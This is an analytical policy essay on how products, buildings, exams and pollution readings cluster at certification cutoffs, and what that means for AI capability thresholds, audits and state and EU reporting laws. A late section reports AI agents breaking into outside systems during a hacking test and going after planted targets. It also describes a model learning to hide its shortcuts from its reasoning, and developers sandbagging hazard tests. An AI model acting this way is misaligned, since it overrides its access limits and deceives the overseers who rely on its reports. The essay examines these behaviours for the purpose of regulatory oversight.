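A refrigerator earns the US Energy Star label by using a certain percentage less electricity than the legal maximum for its size and type. The required saving was 10% until January 2004, 15% until April 2008 and 20% after that. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) studied the models on sale from 2003 to 2011. Most of them either just met the legal limit or just met the Energy Star requirement, and the second cluster moved from 10% to 15% and then to 20%. Manufacturers are very unlikely to have preferred each of these figures in turn by coincidence, so a comparison with a smooth curve is hardly needed to show that they were designing to the requirement.

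Manufacturers usually had a year's notice of a change to the Energy Star requirement. They brought out models that met the new requirement in the year the government announced it, and dropped the old ones after it took effect. Over time, fewer models were at the legal minimum and more were at the Energy Star requirement, so the label probably raised the efficiency of many refrigerators. Models that met the 20% requirement used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 615 for models that never qualified, although the efficient ones were slightly larger. Better technology, rather than the label, may explain part of that 18% gap. Very few models went beyond the requirement unless a stricter one was coming.

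Manufacturers had a good reason to aim for the cutoff, since certified refrigerators sold for 1% to 6% more. Some of the evidence comes from 2010, when 21 models unexpectedly lost the label because their makers had underestimated their electricity use. Manufacturers cut the list prices of these models by about 6%. The models' official electricity figures also rose, which could explain part of the cut. To separate the two effects, Houde compared 50 pairs of refrigerators that looked identical to a buyer but used different amounts of electricity. Labeled models had markups 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points higher, even after accounting for the difference in electricity use.

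Between 10% and 20% of buyers, depending on income, judged efficiency by the star alone and would pay an extra $164 to $430 for it. The more efficient refrigerator in a typical pair saved only about $100 of electricity over its lifetime. Another study of the same market, Houde's *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018), found that the star may help some buyers consider energy use at all, but may lead others to ignore the more accurate figures. A manufacturer gains nothing extra from the first group by exceeding the 20% cutoff, and the second group makes it less worthwhile to serve buyers who would notice the improvement.

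*The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018) simulated which refrigerators manufacturers would have built without the Energy Star label. More models only just met the legal minimum, but a small share far exceeded the Energy Star requirement, and these raised the overall efficiency of the models on offer. Consumers at every income level were better off without the label. But Houde found that the label could still benefit society if energy was cheap or the requirement was very strict.

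That result comes from a simulation, and a related simulation in the 2022 paper gives less discouraging results for the label. In it, the government charged manufacturers $50 for each certified refrigerator. Manufacturers clustered less at the requirement and offered more models at both extremes, but the average refrigerator sold used 13 kilowatt-hours more a year. The two simulations are not directly comparable, because one abolishes the label while the other charges for it, and one measures the efficiency of the models offered while the other measures the electricity used by the models sold. Still, together they suggest that less clustering is a poor goal in itself. It matters more whether a scheme loses more at the top than it gains at the bottom, which depends heavily on how many buyers would look at exact figures if the label disappeared.

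Air conditioners, like refrigerators, clustered at the requirement. Clothes washers did so in 2005 and 2006, but many later models exceeded it. The washer requirement combines energy and water, which makes it harder to hit exactly, and Houde suggests this as a reason for the weaker clustering.

### Buildings one point past Gold

Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a certification scheme for green buildings, has several cutoffs. A project earns points for anything from installing bicycle racks to cleaning up polluted land, and the total decides whether the building is Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum. Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, collected the scores of 5,238 newly built projects. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of scores, leaving out those next to each cutoff. The next table shows the counts around the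 Gold cutoff, 39 of a possible 69 points.

| Points | Label | Projects expected from the curve | Projects observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Silver | 354 | 289 |
| 37 | Silver | 227 | 150 |
| 38 | Silver | 155 | 48 |
| 39 | Gold | 205 | 523 |
| 40 | Gold | 326 | 437 |
| 41 | Gold | 380 | 287 |

Almost eleven times as many buildings scored 39 as scored 38. At the Platinum cutoff, 65 buildings scored 52 and one scored 51. There was no significant jump at 43, an arbitrary score tested as a check. The smaller excess at 40 probably arose because careful project teams aim slightly higher than they need to in case reviewers refuse some points.

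Across all four cutoffs, 798 more buildings than expected had the lowest qualifying score, and another 215 were one point above it. These extra buildings make up about 19% of the projects, and Matisoff and colleagues conclude that the labels made roughly one building in five greener. They estimate that the cutoffs added a modest total of at least 1,570 to 4,190 points, or 0.3 to 0.8 points per building.

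The one-in-five figure is less certain than the jump itself. When the researchers left out two scores on each side of every cutoff instead of one, the excess rose to about 27% of projects. Some of these buildings may also not have moved up. Around Gold, the excess at 39 and 40 points was 429 buildings, but the shortage from 35 to 38 points was only 282. There was also a shortage from 41 points upwards, as expected if some owners had stopped at Gold instead of continuing. But part of that shortage comes from the method. The curve leaves out some of the most common scores but still has to add up to all 5,238 projects, so it is too high elsewhere. The lowest cutoff is even harder to interpret because the data exclude buildings that failed to qualify.

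*Behavioral Responses of Green Builders to Discontinuous Certification Schemes* (Atasoy, 2016) found intense bunching in LEED too, using methods that economists developed for tax thresholds. The pattern held across different versions of LEED and in BREEAM, a similar British scheme. It was weaker in US states with higher energy prices, probably because each improvement saves owners there more money whether or not it earns a better label, so the cutoff matters less to their decisions. An AI company that expects large losses from misuse of its model may likewise pay less attention to exactly where a safeguard cutoff falls.

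If owners do only what a label requires, removing some of the labels should lower their investment. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang simulated this in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, using a model based on LEED buildings certified up to 2014. They replaced the four labels with two, "Low" and "High", and tried three cutoffs between them. The average in the last column counts Certified as 1 and Platinum as 4.

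| Labels | Buildings that move up to reach "High" | Average level of investment |
|---|---|---|
| Four, as in LEED | | 2.39 |
| Two, cutoff at Silver | 106 | 1.84 |
| Two, cutoff at Gold | 128 | 2.02 |
| Two, cutoff at Platinum | 153 | 1.29 |

In every case some buildings moved up, but many more fell back to the minimum for their new label. The loss was smallest with the cutoff at Gold, which is demanding but within reach of many projects. The simulation assumes that every building does the bare minimum for its label. The earlier table shows that many did more, so the simulation probably exaggerates the loss. Rysman and colleagues also warn that people might see the labels differently after the change. Even so, the direction of the result should worry a regulator that plans to merge safeguard bands to make them easier to read.

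### Green buildings that did not save energy

A building can gain LEED points without using less energy, because energy accounts for only about a third of the score. In *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?*, Clay, Severnini and Sun (2021) matched each of 60 certified, federally owned US buildings, most of them retrofitted, with five uncertified federal buildings of similar size and past energy use. They compared how energy use changed in the two groups between 1990 and 2019 and found that certification had no measurable effect on average.

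Buildings differed widely from the average. Energy use was about 17% lower for each additional standard deviation in a building's energy score, but 7% to 11% higher for each additional standard deviation in its water score. Owners could reach the same total score by doing well on energy and badly on water, or the reverse. A building with the first combination used about 25% less energy than a similar uncertified building, while one with the second used about 24% more.

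The sample of sixty buildings was small, with too few in each band to compare, say, Silver with Gold. The study therefore does not show whether the buildings that stretched from 38 points to 39 saved energy. Federal agencies already had to reduce their energy use every year, so the finding is that certification added nothing to what they were already doing. About half the buildings, certified or not, had made other efficiency improvements, but allowing for these did not change the result.

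The study gives reason to be wary of any cutoff on a combined score. If a regulator adds up points for refusals, user monitoring and protection against theft, a developer two points short will look for the two points that are easiest to gain. The total will rise, and the improvement may be real, but it may not be in the protection the regulator was worried about.

### Band edges in British homes

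Anyone who sells or lets a home in the UK needs an energy label. The label gives a score from 1 to 100 and a coloured band from A to G. A score of 68 falls in band D, and 69 falls in band C. In *The Simpler the Better?*, Sejas-Portillo, Moro and Stowasser (2025) used data on more than 7 million sales to compare homes just above and just below each band cutoff. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes the two groups are nearly the same apart from their band.

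According to LSE's *UK home buyers are overpaying for properties with higher energy efficiency rating bands* (2025), buyers paid between £1,100 and £8,500 extra for homes just above a band cutoff, depending on the cutoff, with no corresponding gain in efficiency. The label also showed the exact score, but many buyers evidently still relied on the band.

The jumps also affected what sellers did. Owners whose homes first scored just below the next band were more likely to make energy improvements before the sale, by almost 20% at the cutoff with the largest effect. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 owners would normally have made improvements, about 12 would do so just below that cutoff. *Limited Attention in the Housing Market* (Sejas-Portillo, Comerford and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of about 5 million sales in England and Wales, put the increase at between 0.4% and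 11%.

This is stronger evidence of real improvement than the clustering in LEED, because the researchers could see a home's initial rating and whether its owner then made improvements. But once a home had crossed into the next band, the incentive for further work dropped sharply. Sejas-Portillo and colleagues think this cancels at least part of the environmental benefit. They do not recommend abolishing the bands, but want more research on how to design the label.

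### Tenths of a mile and grams of sugar

Car makers can control a test result more precisely than a homeowner can. The US "gas guzzler" tax, for example, is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon but $1,000 for one rated slightly lower, and it rises in further steps below that. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that manufacturers adjusted their ratings precisely enough to land just above such cutoffs. Raising a car's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 cuts its fuel use by less than half a percent, so the public gains very little from a change that can be worth $1,000 to the manufacturer.

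The labels so far reward a high score, like a cutoff for safeguards, but food warnings work more like a cutoff for hazard scores. Chile requires a warning on the front of packaged food that exceeds a limit on sugar or calories. Producers want to stay under the limit but to cut no more sugar than they must, because sugar helps sell the product. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, found that shoppers moved away from products with warnings, and that producers changed many recipes and clustered at the limits. They estimated that the labels made consumers better off by the equivalent of 1.8% of their spending, and that the producers' response added to the benefit.

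A recipe that stops just under the sugar limit can still be an improvement, because each gram of sugar removed does a little good. Lowering an AI hazard score helps in the same way only if danger falls gradually with the score. If a model scoring 79 could do nearly everything that worries a regulator about a model scoring 81, keeping the score at 79 would let the developer avoid the extra safeguards while protecting almost nobody.

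### Where AI models might cluster

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most natural place to look for clustering in AI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. California's law on frontier models uses a cutoff of 10^26. A developer can plan its compute far more precisely than its test scores, so any cluster should lie close under the cutoff, with a gap just above.

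Clustering would be hard to detect because only a few dozen models come near these cutoffs. If a smooth curve predicts three models in the range just below a cutoff, chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time. An analyst who wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm would have to see at least seven. If the cutoff raised the expected number by half, from 3 to 4.5, the analyst would see seven or more only 17% of the time. Even an effect as strong as the one at LEED's Gold cutoff, where the count was about 2.6 times the expected number, would go undetected in about a third of cases. A failure to find clustering would therefore be weak evidence that developers ignore the cutoffs.

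The compute figures may also be estimates. If a company does not publish the number, outsiders have to work it out from what they know about the model's size, training data or chips. If these estimates can be off by a factor of two in either direction, models clustered between 8 and 10 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere from 4 to 20 × 10^24, making it hard to tell which side of the 10 × 10^24 cutoff each one is on. A gap above the cutoff could also just be the difference between one generation of models and the next, since developers often increase compute in large steps.

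Even a cluster of models just under the cutoff would not prove that developers were trying to avoid it. Developers choose a model's size partly by their budget, the chips they can get and the cost of serving customers, so several companies may arrive at a similar size for the same commercial reasons. Staying under the cutoff also does not necessarily make a model less dangerous, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one and get more ability from the same compute. The refrigerator makers did something comparable when they met the Energy Star requirement by using a refrigerator's size and features, which determine its energy allowance.

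California's law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Few companies are near that figure, and fast-growing ones don't stay there long. A company that triples its revenue every year goes from $450 million to $500 million in about five weeks, and would be unlikely to turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety policy. A slower-growing company, or one that could delay receiving a large payment until January, has more reason to stay below the cutoff. Splitting the business in two would not bring it under the cutoff, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

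Companies' own capability thresholds are a closer comparison for hazard scores, and the OpenAI record described earlier gives some evidence against deliberate clustering. OpenAI could easily have kept GPT-5.3-Codex just under the cutoff for High, but it applied the stricter label. The two GPT-6 Astra biology scores discussed earlier did not fall just under their thresholds either. These are a few results from one company, which chose what to publish, so they are weak evidence about other companies.

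When a company states its limit as a number, as xAI does for how often its models lie, outsiders can compare a model's score with the limit directly. A score just inside the limit would still be hard to interpret. The company might have trained the model until it passed, or it might have tested the model first and then chosen a limit the model already met, in which case the limit changed nothing. With only one or two models, the score could also have landed there by chance. An outsider who sees only the limit and the score cannot tell which explanation is right.

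### The data a regulator would need

Researchers could study LEED because the exact points were public. If LEED had published only the labels, they would have known that 34% of the buildings were Silver and 40% were Gold, but not that 523 scored exactly 39 points and only 48 scored 38. A regulator that receives only bands from AI developers likewise can't see the individual scores, so it can't find out whether its cutoffs are distorting them.

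With so few models, exact final scores would not be enough. It would help more to follow each model's history, as the British researchers did when they looked at a home's first score and its owner's later improvements. Suppose a developer tests a model at regular points during training and gets hazard scores of 60, 68, 75 and 79, with a capability threshold of 80. The developer then stops training, although its original plan called for a quarter more. That one record would be better evidence of an effect than a cluster of five finished models with unknown histories. If the developer had always planned to stop there, the score of 79 would be much weaker evidence.

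The regulator would therefore need the planned and actual compute for each model, the scores of intermediate and unreleased versions, and the reasons for any change of plan. It would also need to know when the developer set each cutoff and when it first saw the relevant scores. Developers already hold most of this information, though some is commercially sensitive. They may also write plans for the regulator that differ from their real ones.

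Changes in the rules can also help establish whether a cutoff affects behavior. Houde could be confident about refrigerators because the cluster twice moved when the requirement changed. If a government raised a compute cutoff from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 and planned training runs then grew to just under the new figure, that would be much stronger evidence of an effect than data from any single point in time. Comparing places could also help, since a developer that does not offer its model in the European Union has much less reason to stay below the European cutoff.

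A regulator could also pool results from several companies by measuring each score's distance from that company's own cutoff. Twenty scores just under twenty different cutoffs would be hard to attribute to chance. To make the distances comparable, the regulator would have to divide each one by the test's standard error. It would also have to include models that companies tested but never released. Otherwise a cluster could appear because companies held back the models that scored too high, as a capability threshold is supposed to make them do.

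## Scores manipulated to cross a cutoff

A cluster of scores just past a cutoff looks the same whether companies improved their products or somebody changed the numbers. The best way to tell the two apart is a second measurement that the company does not control. Without one, researchers can ask whether anybody could have adjusted the product precisely enough to score just past the cutoff. They can also check whether the cluster disappears when the scoring method changes but the product does not.

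### Assessors who can see the result

Irish homes get one of 15 energy grades, from A1 to G. An assessor enters more than 130 characteristics of the home into a program that continuously displays the updated grade. *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values* (Collins and Curtis, 2018) examines homes whose owners had received grants for insulation or better heating. The homes' ratings clustered on the favourable side of most cutoffs after the work, but not before it. The excess was about 4.5% of the homes, or 5,106 ratings.

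The same assessor worked out both ratings after the work was finished, and nobody gained from a better "before" rating. The comparison therefore shows that the grades affected the later ratings, but it doesn't show that those ratings were honest or that the improvement was real.

Collins and Curtis looked for signs of cheating and found nothing conclusive. No assessor with at least 300 ratings was unusually likely to give ratings just inside a cutoff. Homes just inside a cutoff stood out only for their higher share of low-energy lighting. Owners could have changed a few bulbs, or assessors could have entered a higher figure, and both are equally easy to do. Collins and Curtis thought the owners' efforts were the simpler explanation. Their earlier conference paper, *Evidence, drivers and sources of distortions in the distribution of building energy ratings* (2017), had called much the same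 pattern misrepresentation.

Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, blamed the assessors. They studied 77,444 homes sold between 2010 and 2015 and found the strongest clustering at grade cutoffs among existing homes, which they assumed nobody had altered. They found no such pattern in social housing, where a better grade does not bring in more rent. Because assessors charge a flat fee, Hyland and colleagues suspect that assessors are lenient to win repeat business. But an owner could still have changed some bulbs before the sale on the assessor's advice, and only a second visit to the homes could settle the question.

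### Exams marked by the pupils' own schools

The evidence from New York is much clearer. To graduate, high-school pupils there need to reach certain scores, usually 55 or 65 out of 100, on the state's Regents exams. Until 2012, teachers at the pupils' own schools marked these exams. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues found sharp jumps in the number of pupils at both cutoffs. Pupils could not have caused these jumps by studying just hard enough, because only the graders had the chart that converts exam points into a final score.

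From 2004 to 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cutoff, or about 6% of all core exams taken. A rule made this easier by requiring schools to mark maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, a narrow fail, but not if it was a narrow pass. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams just below the cutoffs, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

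Dee and colleagues think many teachers simply wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Pressure on schools to improve their results did not explain the pattern. The false passes raised some pupils' chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But they also made pupils about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma, perhaps because they moved on without learning the basics. Staff at an AI company who believe that a model is safe could distort a result for similar reasons, and rules aimed only at greed would miss such cases.

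Cannabis growers also have a round number to aim for, because buyers pay more for products high in THC, the main psychoactive ingredient. Zoorob (2021) found that the number of legal cannabis products in Nevada and Washington state jumps where reported THC reaches 20%. Growers can breed stronger plants, but they can hardly control THC precisely enough to cause a jump at exactly 20%. This suggests that laboratories adjusted their figures or that growers chose which figures to use.

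### Chinese air before and after automation

Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which counted "blue-sky days", meaning days with a pollution index of 100 or less. A city got full marks for air quality if at least 85% of the year's days were blue-sky days, and officials' promotions depended partly on such marks.

Officials could achieve a blue-sky day honestly by closing factories or banning cars. Ghanem and Zhang (2013) argue in *Effortless Perfection* that this could produce a cluster on the good side of the cutoff but not a jump right at it, because the weather keeps officials from hitting an exact figure. Using confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010, they found that the number of readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres wide) jumped at the cutoff in about half the cities. They found no such jump for sulphur dioxide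 or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom decided whether a day counted. The suspicious readings were more common on days with good visibility, when a false report would have been hardest to notice.

Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data*, estimate that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were false. Estimates like this count only false readings near the cutoff. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked beyond the cutoff by comparing readings before and after cities began sending them to the central government automatically and in real time, mostly around 2013 and 2014. At 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after the change,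 although the instruments for measuring PM10 stayed the same and satellite measurements of haze did not jump.

That rise is far too large to come only from cities that had lowered a reading of 102 to 99. Many must have understated pollution on days nowhere near the cutoff. A regulator that finds no cluster at a cutoff therefore cannot conclude that the scores weren't manipulated.

Automation and outside marking both stopped people with a stake in the number from producing it. Moving the cutoff has a much weaker record. China raised the share of blue-sky days that a city needed for a national environmental award from 80% to 85% in 2007, according to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, yet Greenstone and colleagues still found large-scale underreporting five or more years later. Hyland and colleagues describe a study by Pierce and Snyder of vehicle emissions tests after the standards became stricter.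 Testers had shifted scores into the passing range for half of the vehicles that would have passed the old standard but should have failed the new one.

### Setting the pass mark too high on purpose

If a regulator cannot do the scoring itself, it can design a test that accounts for cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) show in *Test Design under Falsification* that the best test may have a pass mark above the regulator's true requirement.

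Suppose a regulator wants to approve models with safeguard scores of at least 80. Approval is worth 10 to a developer, but each point it fakes takes away 1, through effort and the risk of a scandal. If the pass mark is 80, every developer with a true score between 70 and 80 will cheat and pass. If the regulator raised the mark to 90, a developer at 79 would have to fake 11 points and would lose more than it gained from approval. Developers between 80 and 90 would still cheat, but the regulator wants to approve their models anyway. It would therefore approve exactly the models it wants to, although many of the scores would be false.

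Raising the pass mark works only while cheating is expensive. If each false point costs 0.4, a developer can afford to fake 25 points, and the regulator would need a pass mark of 105 on a scale that ends at 100. Perez-Richet and Skreta would instead guarantee approval only at 100 and give lower scores a chance of approval just large enough to remove any gain from cheating. A developer that honestly reports 78 would be approved 12% of the time. If cheating is cheaper still, the regulator also has to turn away some models that meet its requirement. If cheating costs nothing, the test is useless unless the regulator can detect it.

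A serious objection to the high pass mark is that a developer with a true score of 85 will fail if it refuses to cheat, while a rival with the same true score passes by cheating. The regulator also has to know roughly how much effort or money cheating takes.

Whether a regulator should set a high cutoff depends on how developers reach it. Qiu and Shan (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, compare applicants who fake their qualities with applicants who really improve them, where each applicant must pass two tests. If applicants fake, the best tests are stricter than the true requirement. If they really improve, the regulator should use its true requirement and give both tests at once, so that nobody can improve for one test and slip back before the other. For AI, this would mean testing the same frozen version of a model for every kind of safeguard.

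More thorough testing can also give developers more reason to cheat. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who tests a worker on probation and cannot promise how it will act later. To deter manipulation, the employer must limit how intensively it tests at any moment. It either accepts the losses from waiting and decides correctly, or decides immediately and risks a mistake.

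### Reacting less to the score

A regulator can also weaken the motive to cheat by making rewards depend less on the score. In Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), developers would exaggerate more when each extra point brings a larger reward, and some are better at exaggerating than others. The regulator wants each developer's reward to match its true score.

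In the paper's main numerical example, skill at gaming varies as much as true scores do, and the two are unrelated. If the regulator raises the reward by one point for each point of reported score, its decisions are no more accurate than if it ignored the scores. If it instead keeps adjusting to the exaggeration it sees until it has no reason to change again, it settles at 0.68 points of reward per point of score. Lowering this to 0.59 reduces the mean squared error by about 9%. Near 0.68, a slightly weaker reaction does almost no harm by itself, and it noticeably reduces the exaggeration, which makes the scores more informative.

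The regulator has to commit to this rule in advance. Once developers exaggerate less, a weight of 0.74 on their scores is justified, so officials will be tempted to react more strongly than they promised. The advice also depends on developers differing in their skill at gaming scores. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, the regulator could subtract it. If developers raise their scores through real safety work, the regulator may want to react more strongly to encourage that work.

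### Sharp cutoffs, random cutoffs and continuous rewards

With a sharp cutoff, developers just short of it can gain a lot by adding a few false points to their scores, while other developers gain nothing by doing so. If the reward instead rises continuously with the score, every developer has a small incentive to exaggerate.

To compare them, suppose that true safeguard scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that models above 80 are safe. Approval is again worth 10, but exaggerating by x points now lowers the payoff by x²/10, so larger lies are harder to sustain. A continuous scheme gives a reward of 0.1 per point, for the same total of 10.

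| Scheme | True scores of developers that exaggerate | Largest exaggeration | Unsafe models approved, per 100 models | Safe models rejected, per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 80 | 70 to 80 | 10 points | 10 | 0 |
| Cutoff at 90 | 80 to 90 | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff drawn at random from 80 to 100 | 79 to 100 | 2.5 points | 0.1 | 8 |
| Continuous reward | Nearly all | 0.5 points | No approval decision | No approval decision |

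Developers exaggerate their scores by about half a point on average under every scheme, but the harm differs. Under the continuous scheme, nearly every score is too high by the same half point, which the regulator can subtract. With a cutoff at 80, a third of the approved models are unsafe. A fixed penalty for lying would widen this difference. Even a small penalty would outweigh the tiny gain from adding half a point under the continuous scheme, but many developers just below a cutoff would still take the risk.

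The random cutoff looks worse than a fixed cutoff at 90, but it is safer if the regulator has underestimated how easy cheating is. If exaggerating a score takes only a quarter of the effort the regulator assumed, the fixed cutoff lets through 10 unsafe models per 100, and the random cutoff about 2.

If a regulator blocks every model that scores below 80, a developer whose model scores 79.6 has the same reason to cheat as under a pass-fail label, even if developers must report exact scores. To avoid this, the consequences also have to change gradually with the score, for instance through more frequent inspections or tighter limits on who may use the model as the score falls.

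### Contaminated tests and hidden shortcuts in AI

AI developers are in a similar position to the Irish assessors because they run many of their own tests and can adjust the prompts, tools and settings while watching the score. No company is publicly known to have falsified a safety score to get under a capability threshold, but test scores have been misleading in other ways.

Contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions or their answers in training, can inflate a score. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and public discussion of those flaws can end up in training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Researchers had disclosed these flaws only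 recently, between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. The new test confirmed that the improvement was real, though with only 20 flaws, a success rate of 80% would have a standard error of about 9 points.

Contamination inflates hazard scores, so any error it causes is toward too much caution. A developer that wanted to cheat on a hazard test would instead train the model to fail similar questions, or put little effort into drawing out its abilities. Contamination is more worrying in safeguard tests, because it makes the safeguards look better than they are. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for Sol. To interpret that gain, a regulator would need to know how closely the attacks used in training resembled those in the test.

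A developer could also spoil a measurement by accident. Suppose it penalises a model during training for taking shortcuts, and the penalty mistakenly applies to the model's written reasoning as well. The model might then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts while still taking them. A regulator that counted only the open admissions would record a safety improvement that had not happened. To notice the problem, the developer would need another way to detect shortcuts, much as Greenstone and colleagues used satellites to check the cities' reports.

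Sometimes the model itself cheats. The breach of Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during a hacking test. OpenAI later took the hardest tasks from that test and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests that imitated the original setting, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging as long as it did not recognise the trap.

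### Secret questions, hidden cutoffs and audits

Keeping test questions secret is the most direct defence against contamination. Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that a question is most informative about the strongest models when its difficulty is close to what those models can do, and that it loses value in proportion to its exposure. They recommend that evaluators publish how they write, choose and score questions, so that outsiders can judge the method, but protect the questions themselves.

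Keeping test questions secret is expensive. Few experts can write questions that are hard enough for the best models, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise as models improve. A question may also leak the first time an evaluator sends it to a model on the developer's computers, so the evaluator has to keep replacing questions or run the test on machines that the developer cannot monitor. When a developer writes its own secret test, as OpenAI did, this guards against accidental contamination but doesn't protect the regulator from manipulation by the developer, so someone else has to hold the questions.

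Hiding the cutoff is less promising. New York kept its conversion charts from pupils so they could not aim for 65, but teachers had the charts and could. AI companies usually write their own capability thresholds, so those thresholds cannot be hidden from them. If a regulator set a secret cutoff, developers could narrow it down from the regulator's past decisions, and honest developers would not know how much protection to build. Drawing a random cutoff for each model would stop developers from working it out from past decisions, but it would treat identical models differently, which a court might not accept.

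Audits have fewer drawbacks. Collins and Curtis recommend revisiting homes just on the favourable side of a cutoff, and Hyland and colleagues would concentrate audits where the clustering is strongest. Suppose approval is worth 10, cheating is free, and a developer caught cheating in an audit loses its approval and pays a fine of 40. A 20% chance of an audit is then enough to deter cheating. If 50 of 1,000 results a year are just inside the cutoff, auditing 20% of those 50 takes 10 audits, compared with 200 for auditing 20% of all results.

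But if the regulator audits only scores from 80 to 85, a developer that cheats will report 86. The chance of an audit should therefore fall gradually with distance from the cutoff and never reach zero, especially since the Chinese cities falsified many readings far from their own cutoff. With only a few dozen advanced models a year, a regulator could check every one that scores near a threshold.

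Hazard scores just below the capability threshold are the ones to check. Independent testers would need the version of the model that the developer tested, the developer's records of its test runs and enough time to try better prompts and tools. Developers will probably ask for a re-test whenever a model scores just above the threshold, and some of those requests will be justified. If regulators grant them without also re-testing models just below the threshold, they will repeat New York's mistake of re-marking only the exams that narrowly failed.

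## Bands for the public and detail for the regulator

Publishing all the records, prompts and tools that an official needs to check a hazard score could help attackers and competitors. A developer can avoid this by writing its report in versions with different levels of detail for different readers. For Heron, the public might see "60 to 80%", the regulator 62% with its standard error, and an outside tester the record of all 400 attempts. The regulator could use the exact score to confirm that the public band was correct.

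US state laws give regulators little of this extra detail. When a company releases a model in California, the law entitles officials to roughly the same test results that anyone can read on the company's website. The European Union asks for much more but could not enforce its rules until August 2026.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that explains how it sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries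 of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not specify how detailed a summary has to be, so a developer could plausibly comply by reporting only a band.

The company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state.

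The state receives some information that the public does not. About every three months, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A draft described in a California State Assembly analysis would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

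The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A false label can therefore lead to a penalty, although $1 million is less than a day's revenue for any company large enough to be covered by all the rules. The ban probably works better with exact scores than with bands. A prosecutor can prove a statement false if a company reports 62% when its records show 82%, but would find it much harder to prove that a risk was not "low".

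New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies publish much the same documents as in California. But under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to demand exact scores without a new law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original act would have let the attorney general see companies' unredacted safety protocols. The final version does not include that right.

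Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks become compulsory a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors see the unredacted versions of everything a company publishes, though the company may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit report, so an auditor whom the company chooses and pays can see more than the agency that enforces the law. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, which would help researchers compare companies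 if the summaries contain numbers.

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin to demand information, inspect models or order recalls on 2 August 2026. The code is voluntary, but it describes one way to comply with the act. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and allow a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation. They must also forecast when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, a forecast that a regulator could not easily make from labels alone.

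The EU's AI Office receives the company's complete framework within five business days after it is finished, and a Model Report before each release. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Model Report must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable. But the company has to publish a summary only if the model may pose more risk than others on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticises this because it leaves outsiders with little to examine.

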